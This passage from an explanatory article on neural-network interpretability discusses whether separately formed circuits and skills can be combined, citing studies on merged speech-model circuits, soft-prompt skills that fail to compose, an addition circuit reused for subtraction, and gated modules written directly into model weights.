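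None of the 39 circuits can transcribe syllables individually, as Wei and colleagues note, but merging them didn't create this ability. With the same template and the same circuit for the order, the separate circuits transcribe syllables slightly better than the merged ones. No vowel circuit uses a consonant circuit's output. The ability comes from running many detectors, picking the one that most exceeds its threshold, and arranging the results according to a rule that people wrote.

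The merged modules are also only partly unified. While 99.5 percent of the matrices could be shared by at least two circuits, only 30.3 percent could be shared by all of them. In the other 69.7 percent, different sounds still need different masks. Sharing a matrix means only that the detectors still work with the union of their masks, and they may originally have relied on different weights.

Even a completely successful merge can show only that circuits are compatible, which is useful to know for editing models, and not in what order they formed. One training process adjusted all of HuBERT's weights together, and the string-editing model was trained on all ten operations from the start. Circuits cut from such a network already use compatible signals, much as the name and colour tasks in GPT-2 medium use the same mover heads. They would fit together whether they had formed separately, formed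 together or developed from one another.

### Skills trained apart

The alternative is to train the parts separately, as *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) did with soft prompts. These are short blocks of learned input vectors that make a language model with fixed weights perform a skill. One skill shifts a row of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning the result into 66747328. The paper trained the soft prompt for each skill without examples of the other.

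When a prompt contained both blocks, the model rarely performed both skills correctly in a single run. Average accuracy was at most 7.6 percent in each of seven experiments with different models and tasks. The skills mostly worked when used separately. When the model applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second run, average accuracy was 88.2 to 100 percent.

Position explains part of the failure. Leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between a block and its digits suppressed the skill in 63 of 66 cases. The researchers therefore retrained the skills with random material in the gap. On the smallest model, every skill then scored 100 percent alone and kept working when material was inserted this way, but the median accuracy for pairs was still only 0.3 percent.

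Training a skill alongside a fixed partner worked much better. Median accuracy on pairs reached 98.0 percent in one model and 95.3 percent in another. But accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 percent when the researchers replaced the partner with a different block for the same operation, although every replacement worked well alone. The retrained skill had adapted to its partner block rather than to the operation that block performs. Because the skill was also formed with that block present, the pair resembles a new part built on an old one.

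Another complication in calling these skills circuits is that, although the blocks formed separately, the model's fixed layers do the computing, and those layers formed together in earlier training.

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Philip Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) moved a circuit from one network to another. They trained a small transformer to add, copied its weights into a larger one, and then trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. In a sample model, 42 of the 48 copied parts that they counted still contributed to addition, and 40 also contributed to subtraction with a positive answer. Restoring the copied weights every 100 training steps lowered accuracy, so the addition circuit had to change to be useful for subtraction. The addition circuit formed separately, but the subtraction circuit never existed on its own. Models that learned both operations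 from the start reused their parts in a similar way.

Parts that never interact are easier to combine. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write modules directly into a model's weights, without training. Each module has a gate that keeps its output at exactly zero unless the prompt calls for it. Modules for six subtasks raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 19.95 to 41.05 without measurable side effects. A module could be added only if it left the others' predictions on practice problems unchanged. Because this design keeps the modules independent, they can't form a second-order circuit.

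Fu and colleagues have probably come closest to joining two working parts by hand. They corrected the signal between a looped transformer's passes, though both lookups used the same layers. To join two distinct circuits, researchers could freeze the weights of both and train only a small connector that translates one circuit's output into a form the other can use.
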